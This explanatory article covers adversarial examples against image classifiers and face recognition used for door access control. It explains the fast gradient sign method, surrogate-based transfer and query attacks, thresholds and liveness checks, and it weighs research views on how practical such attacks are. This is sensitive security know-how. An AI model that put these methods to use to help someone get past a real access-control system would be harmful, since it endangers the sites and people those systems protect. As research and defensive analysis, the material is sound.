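# Published adversarial-example research and the security of deployed image classifiers in access control

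## Adversarial examples and how a camera decides to open a door

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs. A researcher takes a photo that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels correctly, and changes the brightness of its pixels by amounts that people hardly notice. The classifier then puts the photo in a different category, often with high confidence. Airports, offices and phone makers use face recognition, which relies on closely related models, for access control.

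In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024, on images and other subjects. Many researchers also publish their code. It is much less clear how useful this work is to someone who wants to get through a particular door, because an attack has to work on the whole deployed system, meaning the product in use, which includes the camera, the software checks, the decision rule and the people who oversee it, as well as the model.

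### How small is a small change?

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, called the perturbation. Researchers usually cap the perturbation's size, because a large enough change could turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, and the classifier would then be right to answer "cat". Most papers state the cap in one of two norms, which are ways of summarizing the whole list of changes as a single number.

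The L-infinity norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

A limit of 0.01 in the L∞ norm lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than a hundredth of the range from black to white. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so this is about two and a half levels. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

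$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L2 and L-infinity norms can give very different sizes for the same change to an image. In a 100-by-100 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 1. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives the same L2 norm, but the L-infinity norm rises to 1. A success rate in a paper therefore means little without the norm and the limit used.

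Both norms are also only proxies for what people notice. A scarf makes a large change to a face image by either measure, but it doesn't attract attention at a door.

### Why small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total, called the score, with a cut-off. Suppose the classifier takes in 10,000 pixels and its weights are a mix of 0.01 and −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01.

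The worst possible change is easy to find because it brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative weight. Each pixel then raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 pixels raise it together, for a total of 1. If the cut-off is 0 and the image started at −0.4, it ends at 0.6 and the answer flips.

If the same changes have random signs instead, most of their effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. A classifier can therefore be stable under camera noise and still fail under a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

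Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalized this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $n$ pixels, weights of average size $m$ and a limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel, the worst change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. The same limit per pixel therefore allows a larger change in the score when the image has more pixels.

Experiments show the same gap between random and chosen changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network to read handwritten digits. Chosen changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel (the L2 norm scaled for the number of pixels) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors.

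A deep network has no single list of weights to read off. It does have a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which a tiny change to that pixel would raise the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into what is now the textbook attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) and $J$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The formula keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a two-class linear classifier, this is the same calculation as in the worked example above.

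The gradient in the formula depends on $\theta$, so an attacker needs white-box access to compute it, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. The attacker must also be able to give the model exact pixel values, which a person standing in front of a camera cannot do.

Where those conditions hold, the method is highly effective. On handwritten digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible, but they argue that people can still read the digits easily because the images are almost purely black and white. Their well-known demonstration on a photograph used $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

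Linearity is a less settled explanation for why deep networks fail. Many of these networks are linear in pieces, meaning that the output follows a straight line within a small region of possible images and bends at the border to the next region. If the linear explanation is right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them in different regions, with more bends along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The sum over 10,000 pixels is therefore exact for a linear classifier and a helpful intuition for a deep one, though the attack works on both.

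### Where the idea came from

People were deceiving trained classifiers well before deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter. Fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material had fooled biometric readers even earlier.

In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to attack classifiers. One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, evaded detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which they had presented in 2013. Their attacker changes a file so that the detector rates it as harmless as possible, while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. They also considered an attacker who does not know the detector and trains a surrogate, a model that stands in for it.

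Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in the L2 norm, that would produce a chosen wrong label. They also found that many of the images they had made to fool one network fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different pictures. This property, called transfer, matters a good deal for door cameras. Goodfellow and colleagues released a one-step formula at the end of 2014 and presented it at a conference in 2015. The formula made it quick to produce such images in bulk, for attack and for training.

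### From the camera to the lock

At a door, the model is one stage among several, and a failure at any of them normally leaves the door shut.

The camera first has to capture a usable image, and this can fail. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, a NIST study of face recognition at aircraft boarding, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) describe airport visits in June 2019 during which some cameras would not trigger and others triggered only after the passenger moved away and came back. Some cameras also check image quality and discard images that fall short.

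Next, the software looks for a face in the frame. If it finds none, which can happen when someone wears sunglasses, it passes nothing on. If it finds one, the system prepares it for the model. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual steps as removing noise, aligning the face to a standard position and normalising the pixel values. The model therefore receives different pixel values from those the camera recorded.

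Liveness detection, which standards documents call "presentation attack detection", checks that a live person is in front of the camera. It is meant to stop presentation attacks, which try to deceive a biometric system by showing its camera something such as a printed photo or a mask. An injection attack bypasses the camera and replaces its data, so a check that looks only for masks and photos may miss it. Adversarial examples can arrive by either route, but many presentation attacks don't involve one. If an attacker holds up a stolen photo of an employee, for instance, the model correctly scores the photo as similar to the employee. Liveness detection sometimes flags a genuine user as fake. Products also differ in the step at which they run it.

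Then the model does its part. It turns the prepared face into a list of numbers called a template, and training has arranged matters so that two photos of one person give similar lists. The system compares the new template with one that it stored when the person enrolled. A common measure is cosine similarity,

$$s(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. This is a difference from the textbook classifier with its fixed set of labels. A face system can recognise somebody who enrolled yesterday without any retraining, and an attack on it has to move a similarity score instead of a label.

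The system counts the comparison as a match if the score reaches a set threshold. The decision to open may also depend on a card, a code, a second attempt or a guard. People can weaken this last stage as well as strengthen it. Grother and colleagues describe an impostor who fails the face check at the boarding gate, appeals to the airline's staff and quite likely boards after they look at the documents.

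Door systems also differ in how many stored templates they compare a face with. If the visitor first presents a card, the system checks the face against the cardholder's template, which is called verification, or one-to-one comparison. Without a card, the system searches the templates of everyone enrolled, which is called identification, or one-to-many comparison.

### The threshold and the false match rate

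Two photos of the same person never give identical templates, because light, angle and age affect the result, and two strangers can look alike. Any threshold therefore produces some errors, and the operator chooses the balance between false matches and false non-matches. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) use the standard terms for the two error rates. The false match rate is the probability that a comparison between two different people results in a match. The false non-match rate is the probability that a comparison between a person and their own enrolled template does not.

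The false match rate and the false non-match rate depend on the same threshold, so moving it to lower one raises the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a door opens at a score of 0.6. Out of a million comparisons between strangers, 100 score above that, which is a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Out of 1,000 attempts by genuine users, 990 pass and 1% fail. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.7, only 5 of the million comparisons between strangers pass, but the number of genuine attempts that pass also drops to about 960, because users who are wet from the rain or have a new beard score between 0.6 and 0.7. The change cuts false matches by a factor of 20 and quadruples the failures among genuine users. Improving both rates at once requires a better model or better pictures.

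NIST's guidelines for logging in to digital services give a sense of scale, though they weren't written for doors. They require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. Operators usually prefer stricter settings, because a rejected user can try again or use another method.

A single threshold does not give everyone the same protection. The guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for all demographic groups and rule out a separate threshold for each, so even the group with the most false matches has to meet the limit. In the boarding study, women and people of certain nationalities, often East Asian, tended to produce more false matches, though some algorithms did considerably better than others. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the best algorithms now perform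 similarly on the established one-to-one tests and that competition is moving to difficult capture conditions and demographics. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps between groups remain.

One-to-many doors need a much stricter threshold, because a stranger is compared with every enrolled template. At 1 in 10,000 per comparison and 420 people enrolled, a random outsider would match somebody about 4% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Grother and colleagues set their threshold so that 1 outsider in 3,333 matched anyone in a gallery of 420 passengers, or roughly 1 in 1.4 million per comparison under the same assumption. With each of seven algorithms, at least 99.5% of travellers could still board at the first attempt. Grother and colleagues add that 1 in 3,333 would mean a mismatch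 about once in eight flights. That rate seems too high, since it counts every passenger as an outsider, and they say outsiders are a very small share of the people who step up to the camera.

Testers measure the false match rate with "zero-effort" impostors, which are other people's faces presented with no attempt at deception. They are equivalent to the random signs in the linear example. This matters for security because the rate measures only how often a face crosses the threshold by chance, not how far a deliberately chosen change would move it. NIST gives this as a reason for supporting only limited use of biometrics, and it allows them only together with a physical authenticator, something the user has.

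The guidelines recommend that systems accept fewer than 7% of impostors in tests with presentation attacks. That limit is 700 times the 0.01% limit for impostors who do nothing to fool the system.

### What the attacker can see

Mostly testers, not attackers, have white-box access. NIST describes it as a very strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst-case adversary. It is also the natural starting point for an adaptive attack, a test attack designed with knowledge of the defence. Withstanding attacks under these conditions is some reason to trust a system, but failing shows only that an attacker with the system's parameters could beat it.

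Black-box access means that an attacker can see at most a model's answers, not its parameters. Papers call an attack grey-box when it falls between white-box and black-box, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker rarely knows nothing. Anyone who walks up to a face reader knows that it takes images as input, that it tells faces apart and that it must have been trained on faces. The attacker does not know the exact model, threshold or processing in between.

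Without the model's parameters, an attacker cannot compute a gradient and needs another method. One way is to query the system repeatedly, adjusting the image after each response. This is easier if the system returns a score, because the attacker can then see small improvements. If it returns only a final decision, the attacker has to search for the boundary between acceptance and rejection. At a door, the attacker normally sees only whether it opens, and the ranking of likely candidates remains inside the system.

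Querying also takes many attempts. NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to produce one adversarial example, which is easy to do against an online service but rather conspicuous in person. NIST's digital identity guidelines, which door owners are not obliged to follow, would stop the process sooner. For a system with adequate liveness detection, they allow 10 consecutive failures, then require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and disable the biometric after at most 100 failures.

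The alternative to querying the target is transfer, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model, with white-box access, and hopes that it also fools the target. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, a study of commercial image-recognition services, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) call querying the more powerful method and transfer the stealthier and cheaper one, since transfer needs no information from the target. Published code and models could matter most to an attacker who uses transfer, but how often it succeeds has to be measured. The two methods can also be combined, because an attacker can use the target's answers to train the surrogate.

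### Getting in as someone else

Someone attacking a face recognition system may try to avoid being recognised as themselves, which is called dodging, or to be accepted as a particular other person, which is called impersonation. In papers on general image classifiers, the corresponding terms are "untargeted", for attacks that seek any wrong answer, and "targeted", for attacks that seek one chosen wrong answer.

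Dodging achieves little at a door, because the door stays closed to anyone the system fails to recognise. It is a real threat where a system is used to identify people who should be kept out, such as the compulsive gamblers entering a casino whom Grother and colleagues mention. An employee who wants to enter without leaving a trace under his own name has to impersonate a colleague, because he still needs the door to open.

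Impersonation is harder than dodging because the match threshold limits a match to a small region around each template. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, about one random face in 10,000 lands close enough to a given employee's template to match. A dodger starts inside the region around his own template and can leave it in almost any direction, while an impersonator starts outside and has to reach the region around a particular person's template. He also needs to know something about that person's face, though a photograph is usually easy to get.

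A one-to-many door makes this somewhat easier for an outsider who doesn't care whose name appears in the log, because a match with any enrolled person opens it. With 420 people enrolled, the outsider can hit any of 420 regions. It doesn't help someone who needs to match a specific identity, such as a traveller who sends a confederate through the gate to fake his own departure from a country.

If the door also has liveness detection, an attacker's face must match and pass as live in the same attempt. A disguise that changes the similarity score may itself trigger the liveness check. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international testing standard for presentation attacks, defines a measure for this, the impostor attack presentation match rate, which Grother and colleagues explain as the proportion of attackers who both defeat the check and match the correct identity.

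## Three views of how dangerous published attacks are

Researchers agree that adversarial examples exist and that nobody has found a way to eliminate them. They disagree about how much the published work helps someone who wants to get through a real door. Some treat published attacks as a practical danger. Others think real attackers have easier options and will use those instead. A third group thinks neither claim means much until somebody has tested a particular system, from the camera to the lock. These groups overlap quite a bit. Ian Goodfellow, for example, co-wrote both an early demonstration of the danger and an early critique of the field.

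### Published attacks as a practical danger

This case depends on models sharing weaknesses. If every model failed in its own way, an attacker could learn nothing about a door's classifier by studying another model. Early work on transfer, in which an attack built against one model also fools another, suggested that models often fail in similar ways. Mao and colleagues argue that transfer probably comes from something intrinsic to deep networks, since years of progress have not removed it. If so, a vendor can't expect to avoid it just by training a more accurate model.

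In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer to attack models they could not inspect. Earlier attacks had needed either the model's internals or a large set of training data. Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only submit inputs and read the returned labels. They used those labels to train a surrogate, built adversarial examples on it and sent them to the target. A model on one commercial hosting service misclassified 84% of them, and models on two other services misclassified 96% and 89%. The services had trained these models automatically for the researchers' own accounts, so the targets were classifiers with no camera or liveness detection around them. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success.

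In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues studied attackers who stand in front of a face recognition camera, and named access control as one of the uses at risk. Their follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), explains that they had let the attacker change only the physical objects that appear in the image, not the image itself. Their main example was a pair of glasses. People who see a practical danger think this work brought computer experiments closer to attacks on real entrances.

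The next premise is that an attacker doesn't have to invent any of this. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Just over half of the papers came with source code, which supports the premise even though Apruzzese and colleagues are critics of the field. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that 48% took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. Products built from the same model might well share some of its weaknesses, although the survey did not test this.

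An attacker may also face few consequences for failing, and an online service may never detect the failures. If each attempt had a hypothetical 2% chance of working and attempts were independent, 50 attempts would give the attacker a chance of $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%, of succeeding at least once. If a door followed NIST's limit of 10 consecutive failures before delays begin, the same attacker would have an 18% chance of getting in before the first delay. In practice, attempts are far from independent. A disguise that fails because the target doesn't share the surrogate's weakness will probably fail again, so repeated attempts help the attacker less than the formula suggests.

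Finally, people in this camp don't trust secrecy. Security engineers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay safe even when the attacker knows how it works. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) examined whether secrecy protects image classifiers. It considered attackers who can send only a few queries, see only part of the output, or see only a label, and concluded that systems "remain vulnerable even with limited queries and information". Papernot and colleagues add that their attack got past several proposed defences, because defending the target doesn't change the surrogate.

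The later work is more measured. Mao and colleagues found that transfer attacks on commercial services did poorly on average but could be designed to succeed at a steady rate. They wrote that the services "could use more effort to improve", which is a much weaker claim than calling them unsafe.

### Real attackers have easier options

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include staff of Meta and the antivirus maker Norton, make an economic argument that because no system is foolproof, the purpose of a defence is to raise the attacker's costs. An attacker will attack only if the expected benefit exceeds those costs. A defender should therefore estimate the risk, which is the likelihood of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, and compare it with the price of a countermeasure. On this reasoning, even an attack with terrible consequences may not justify its own defence if attackers have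 a cheaper way to do the same harm.

The head of AI at the security company Sophos said that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why he should prioritize this threat when so many ordinary attacks already get past detection. At a door, ordinary attacks include following an employee in or borrowing a card, and someone who can do either has little reason to train a surrogate model.

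Apruzzese and colleagues support the argument with three case studies of defenses against spam and phishing. In the first, they describe how Facebook stops prohibited posts. The system's first layer looks for automated activity, and the next layers check whether the account is legitimate and whether it behaves like a normal user's. Only the last layer examines the content, using the kind of deep network that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post is blocked typically can't tell which layer blocked it, and the first layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on.

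In the second case study, the researchers looked for adversarial examples in actual use. A security company's phishing detector, which relies on image classifiers, analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July 2022 and sent 9,174 that it classified with low confidence to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Nearly all the tricks they found were crude. The phishers had changed the style of the company name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. The researchers concluded that the phishers were unlikely to have used gradients, though they concede they can't prove it.

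This is useful evidence, but the sample contains only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. An attacker's page that the detector confidently classified as harmless would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore better evidence about attackers who partly succeeded than about the most successful ones.

The third case study is a competition held in August and September 2021. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that each looked the same but got past seven detectors. They could not see how the detectors worked, only the probability each one returned. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with the fewest queries had two members and finished on the last day, while one person working alone finished by day 12 with 608. Apruzzese and colleagues take this to show that query counts,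 which researchers often use to measure how much effort an attack takes, leave out the time and expertise it needs. The competition also supports the opposing view on one point, since secrecy about the detectors did not stop any of the four teams.

### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product where an attack would work only if people couldn't tell the altered input from the original, and could not find a convincing one. For example, someone who pirates a boxing match can crop the picture to evade detection because viewers don't mind, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

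They point out that if guards watch an entrance controlled by face recognition but don't know everyone's face, an intruder can wear any disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face. The disguise need not resemble the intruder's own face, so a limit on how much it changes his appearance is meaningless. If the guard also compares the visitor with the stored photo, the intruder has to fool both the guard and the machine, and would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to glasses that fool only the machine. With no guard, the intruder can look as strange as he likes.

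Gilmer and colleagues argue that the usual experiments study the wrong attacker and that the realistic one often has more freedom, so their view is not reassuring. They demonstrated this on the handwritten-digit model that was then best defended against small changes. Drawing a line across the image in a random direction fooled the model after a median of six queries, and the attack required no knowledge of the model or its training data.

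They also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model makes an ordinary mistake. A zero-effort impostor does this at a door. Many published defences make a model less accurate on unaltered images, which makes this attack easier. A buyer who pays for robustness to tiny pixel changes could therefore end up with a system that lets in more strangers.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in the paper itself with his colleagues' suggestion that a classifier which makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He argues that volume is mostly irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each original, so its outputs fill no volume, yet they fool most undefended models. In his view, security depends on whether an attacker can easily find errors, repeat them and transfer them to other models.

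### Is a robust model worth its price?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the economic case into a formula. A robust model, meaning one that an attacker can't easily fool, usually gives up some accuracy. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model fails on attacks only as often as on anything else. The two models then cost the same when

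$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = \big(c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big)(1-A+z)$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z = pA$. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. This threshold does not account for training, which Raff and colleagues say takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount of computation. They conclude that most companies should not build a robust model.

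The assumption of equal costs does a lot of work here, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. At a door, most ordinary errors mean that an employee has to try again, while a successful attack means an intruder in the building. Writing $r$ for $c_a / c_n$, the same equation gives

$$z = \frac{r\,p\,A}{1 - p + r\,p}$$

Suppose a hypothetical door's classifier is 99% accurate, one entry in 100,000 is an attack, and a break-in costs 10,000 times as much as rejecting an employee. The robust model would be worth having even if it were 9 percentage points less accurate, provided that the extra errors were rejected employees and not admitted strangers. But this assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model. If only 1% of attacks did, the robust model would offer no benefit, because it also fails on at least 1% of them. The formula can therefore support either camp, depending on how often attacks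 work and what a break-in costs.

Raff and colleagues rate black-box attacks of this kind as realistic, but rate white-box attacks as impractical because an attacker with that much access usually has easier ways to do harm. They advise using cheaper protections first. Operators can require another proof of identity before the system makes a prediction, apply rules written by people, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and check a random sample of decisions by hand. Criminals defeated a face check in only one of the paper's eight case studies, using stolen photos and deepfakes.

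Raff and colleagues also name exceptions. They say governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should take robustness seriously, because their attackers have more resources or more to gain. So should anyone whose product puts the model in the attacker's hands. In one of their cases, researchers took apart an antivirus program that anyone could install and learned how to make malware look harmless. Raff and colleagues see robust models as one of the few workable remedies. A door reader that runs its model on the device may be similarly exposed. They also expect that once a company has fixed its ordinary security problems, adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest way in, so a well-protected site can't assume that attackers have easier options.

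### The danger lies in the whole system

Apruzzese and colleagues also supply the main premise of the remaining view, that attackers always face a whole system rather than a model alone. They want researchers to state what an attacker knows about each component of the system and can do to it. Only 20% of the 88 papers they reviewed included experiments on real systems.

An attack's success rate against a model can be much higher than its success rate against the whole access-control system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disguise fools the model in 40% of attempts when the tester supplies it as an image file. If half of those successes still work when the disguise is worn in front of the camera, and a quarter of the remainder also pass liveness detection, the attacker gets in 5% of the time. A test of the model alone would measure only the 40%. Testing each stage separately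 and multiplying the results can also give the wrong rate, because the disguises that work best through the camera may be the ones that liveness detection catches most easily.

A system can also have weaknesses that a more robust model would not fix. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the software that resizes images before the model receives them. The resizing turned one picture into another, and the model labelled the new picture correctly. In another experiment, cars stopped for phantom human figures with no depth because the designers had made the system cautious about people.

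Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2023 about what an outsider could reach in the AI project they worked on, and the answers show how much conditions differ from one system to the next. Only 4.1% described the conditions for a white-box attack, in which outsiders can obtain the model and send it inputs. A larger share, 34.6%, described projects where outsiders could send inputs, whether or not they could also obtain the model. The researchers also asked how many queries an outsider could send and compared the answers with the number that published black-box attacks need.

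| Queries open to an outsider | Share of practitioners | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but hardly any real systems set a limit in that range. They tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, although they found some systems that met the conditions for each of the six kinds of attack they studied. They call for more work on transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor its training data. A door that disables face recognition after 100 failures belongs near the top of the table, where there are few attack papers.

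The survey is limited as evidence about access control because it covered AI projects of all kinds, mostly in Europe and North America, and relied on practitioners' accounts of their own systems. It measured how much access outsiders had to those systems, not whether an attack would work. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher, because practitioners can report only the routes they know about. They also found no link between respondents' security knowledge and outsiders' access, and suggest that business needs may determine access instead. An owner could therefore be wrong to assume that the vendor restricted access for security reasons.

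Insisting on whole-system tests also has drawbacks. Each result applies to one configuration, and a new camera or software update can change the result. If nobody gets in during a test, the tester may have lacked skill. Most owners would have no evidence if they accepted only these tests, so they still need to know how far results from models and laboratories apply to their own systems.

### Where the views part

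Much of this disagreement is about measurable facts, and the most important is probably how well attacks transfer between models. If adversarial examples built on one face recognition model often produce a match with a chosen person on another, keeping the deployed model secret protects little and free attack code is valuable to an intruder, but if they mostly cause random errors, the intruder gains almost nothing. Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong label, so their figures don't show how often an attack produces the chosen match.

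The views also differ on how much of an attack survives the camera, the software checks and liveness detection. People who see a practical danger point to physical demonstrations such as the glasses. Those who want whole-system tests reply that a demonstration against only a model and a camera leaves out the stages most likely to stop the attack. Both groups could be right about different products.

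It is harder to establish what attackers do in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The low counts could mean that attackers choose simpler methods, or that victims don't notice or report adversarial attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues say that investigators do not yet have good methods for recognising such attacks afterwards.

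The economic argument depends on what attacks cost, which can change. According to the head of AI at Sophos, engineering is the expensive part, and the phishing competition took skilled people days or weeks. Published code removes some of that work. AI agents that can write and adapt code might remove much more, and the studies behind the economic argument all date from 2023 or earlier. If agents make it cheap to tailor a published attack to a particular system, simpler methods may no longer be cheaper. Agents will make much less difference if the remaining obstacles are getting physical access to the door and the risk of arrest there.

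## Does an attack built on one model work on another?

An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a surrogate model relies on the door's model making the same mistakes. Researchers have tested this on many pairs of models, with success rates from below 1% to above 80%. The rates vary partly because some pairs are more closely related than others, and partly because researchers define success differently. Many published rates count any wrong answer as a success, even though most wrong answers would not open a door.

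### Why two models make the same mistakes

The linear classifier described earlier gives the simplest explanation. Matching every change to the sign of its weight, within a limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel, moved the score by 1. Suppose the attacker now works out the signs on a surrogate with weights $w_s$ and sends the image to a target with weights $w_t$. The target's score moves by

$$\epsilon \sum_i w_{t,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{s,i})$$

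Each pixel raises the target's score if the two models' signs agree there and lowers it if they disagree. Two unrelated models agree on about half the pixels, so the changes cancel. If the models agree on 60% of the pixels, the score moves by 0.2, and if they agree on 75%, it moves by 0.5. The image in the earlier example started 0.4 below the cut-off, so it would fool the target only if the models agreed on more than 70% of the pixels. An attack can transfer between models that are only partly alike, but it has to move the surrogate's score further than fooling the surrogate requires.

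Trained models agree more than unrelated ones because they learn similar tasks from similar pictures. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why this can be enough even when the models look quite different inside. Network A turns an image $x$ into an internal list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and its weights $w$ turn that list into a score. Network B scrambles the list with an invertible matrix $Q$ and undoes the scrambling in its weights:

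$$f_B(x) = (Q^{\top} w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f_A(x)$$

The two networks give the same score for every image, including altered ones, so a change to the image affects both equally, but a change to the internal list does not. If $Q$ is a random rotation and the list has $H$ numbers, the change to the list that most harms network A has an effect on network B that is, on average, only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ as large. For a list of 512 numbers this is 3.5%, and the change is as likely to help network B as to harm it.

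The same reasoning applies to face recognition. Two systems can store different templates for the same employee, but if one system's templates are a rotation of the other's, the cosine similarity between any two templates is the same in both systems. A photo altered to match a colleague on one system would then match on the other too. Real models are only roughly alike in this way, so attacks transfer only partially between them.

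Gupta and colleagues also tested ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Perturbations aimed at a chosen wrong label worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used to create them as on those that were. These conditions are close to the best case for an attacker, because the attacker's model has the same architecture and training pictures as the target.

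Another explanation is that models trained on similar pictures learn to use the same faint patterns. These patterns help to predict the label, but a small change to the picture can reverse them. For example, a fine texture in the fur might separate two breeds of dog. People ignore the texture, but models become more accurate by using it, so an attack that reverses it may fool more than one model. *RobustBlack* (2024), a test of black-box attacks on defended models, lists this theory alongside several others, including the alignment of weights in the linear example. The theories are compatible, and nobody has shown which matters most.

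Models trained for the same task also tend to have similar decision boundaries, the borders between images that get one answer and images that get another. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) starts from this observation but also shows its limits. Two classifiers both recognised a snake, one mainly from its belly and the other from its head and tail. A perturbation that mainly alters the belly could easily leave the second classifier's answer unchanged. In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that leading face recognition models also relied on different parts of the same photo, which the paper gives as a reason why attacks on faces are hard to transfer.

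### What the attacker doesn't know

An attack can fit its surrogate too closely, exploiting that model's quirks so that it works very well there but poorly on the target. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, compare this to overfitting in machine learning, with the surrogate as the training data and the target as the test data. They say attacks still succeed substantially less often on targets than on surrogates, despite years of work on the problem.

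Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much better attacks transfer between related models. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which judge whether a face image is genuine. The detectors combined six architectures, five sets of training images and two kinds of pretraining, the general training a model gets before learning its specific task. They used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fake images against each detector, then tested the altered images on the other 59.

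More than 99% of the altered fakes passed as genuine on the detector used to make them, but on the other detectors the average was 7% for one attack method and 20% for the other. Depending on the method, success rose by 13 to 22 percentage points when detectors shared an architecture, 9 to 21 points when they shared pretraining, and 3 to 19 points when they shared training images. The method that gained more from a shared architecture gained less from shared training images, so no single measure of similarity between two models would predict transfer for every attack. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, and the detectors were much weaker on kinds of fake missing from their training, so a well-built product could behave differently.

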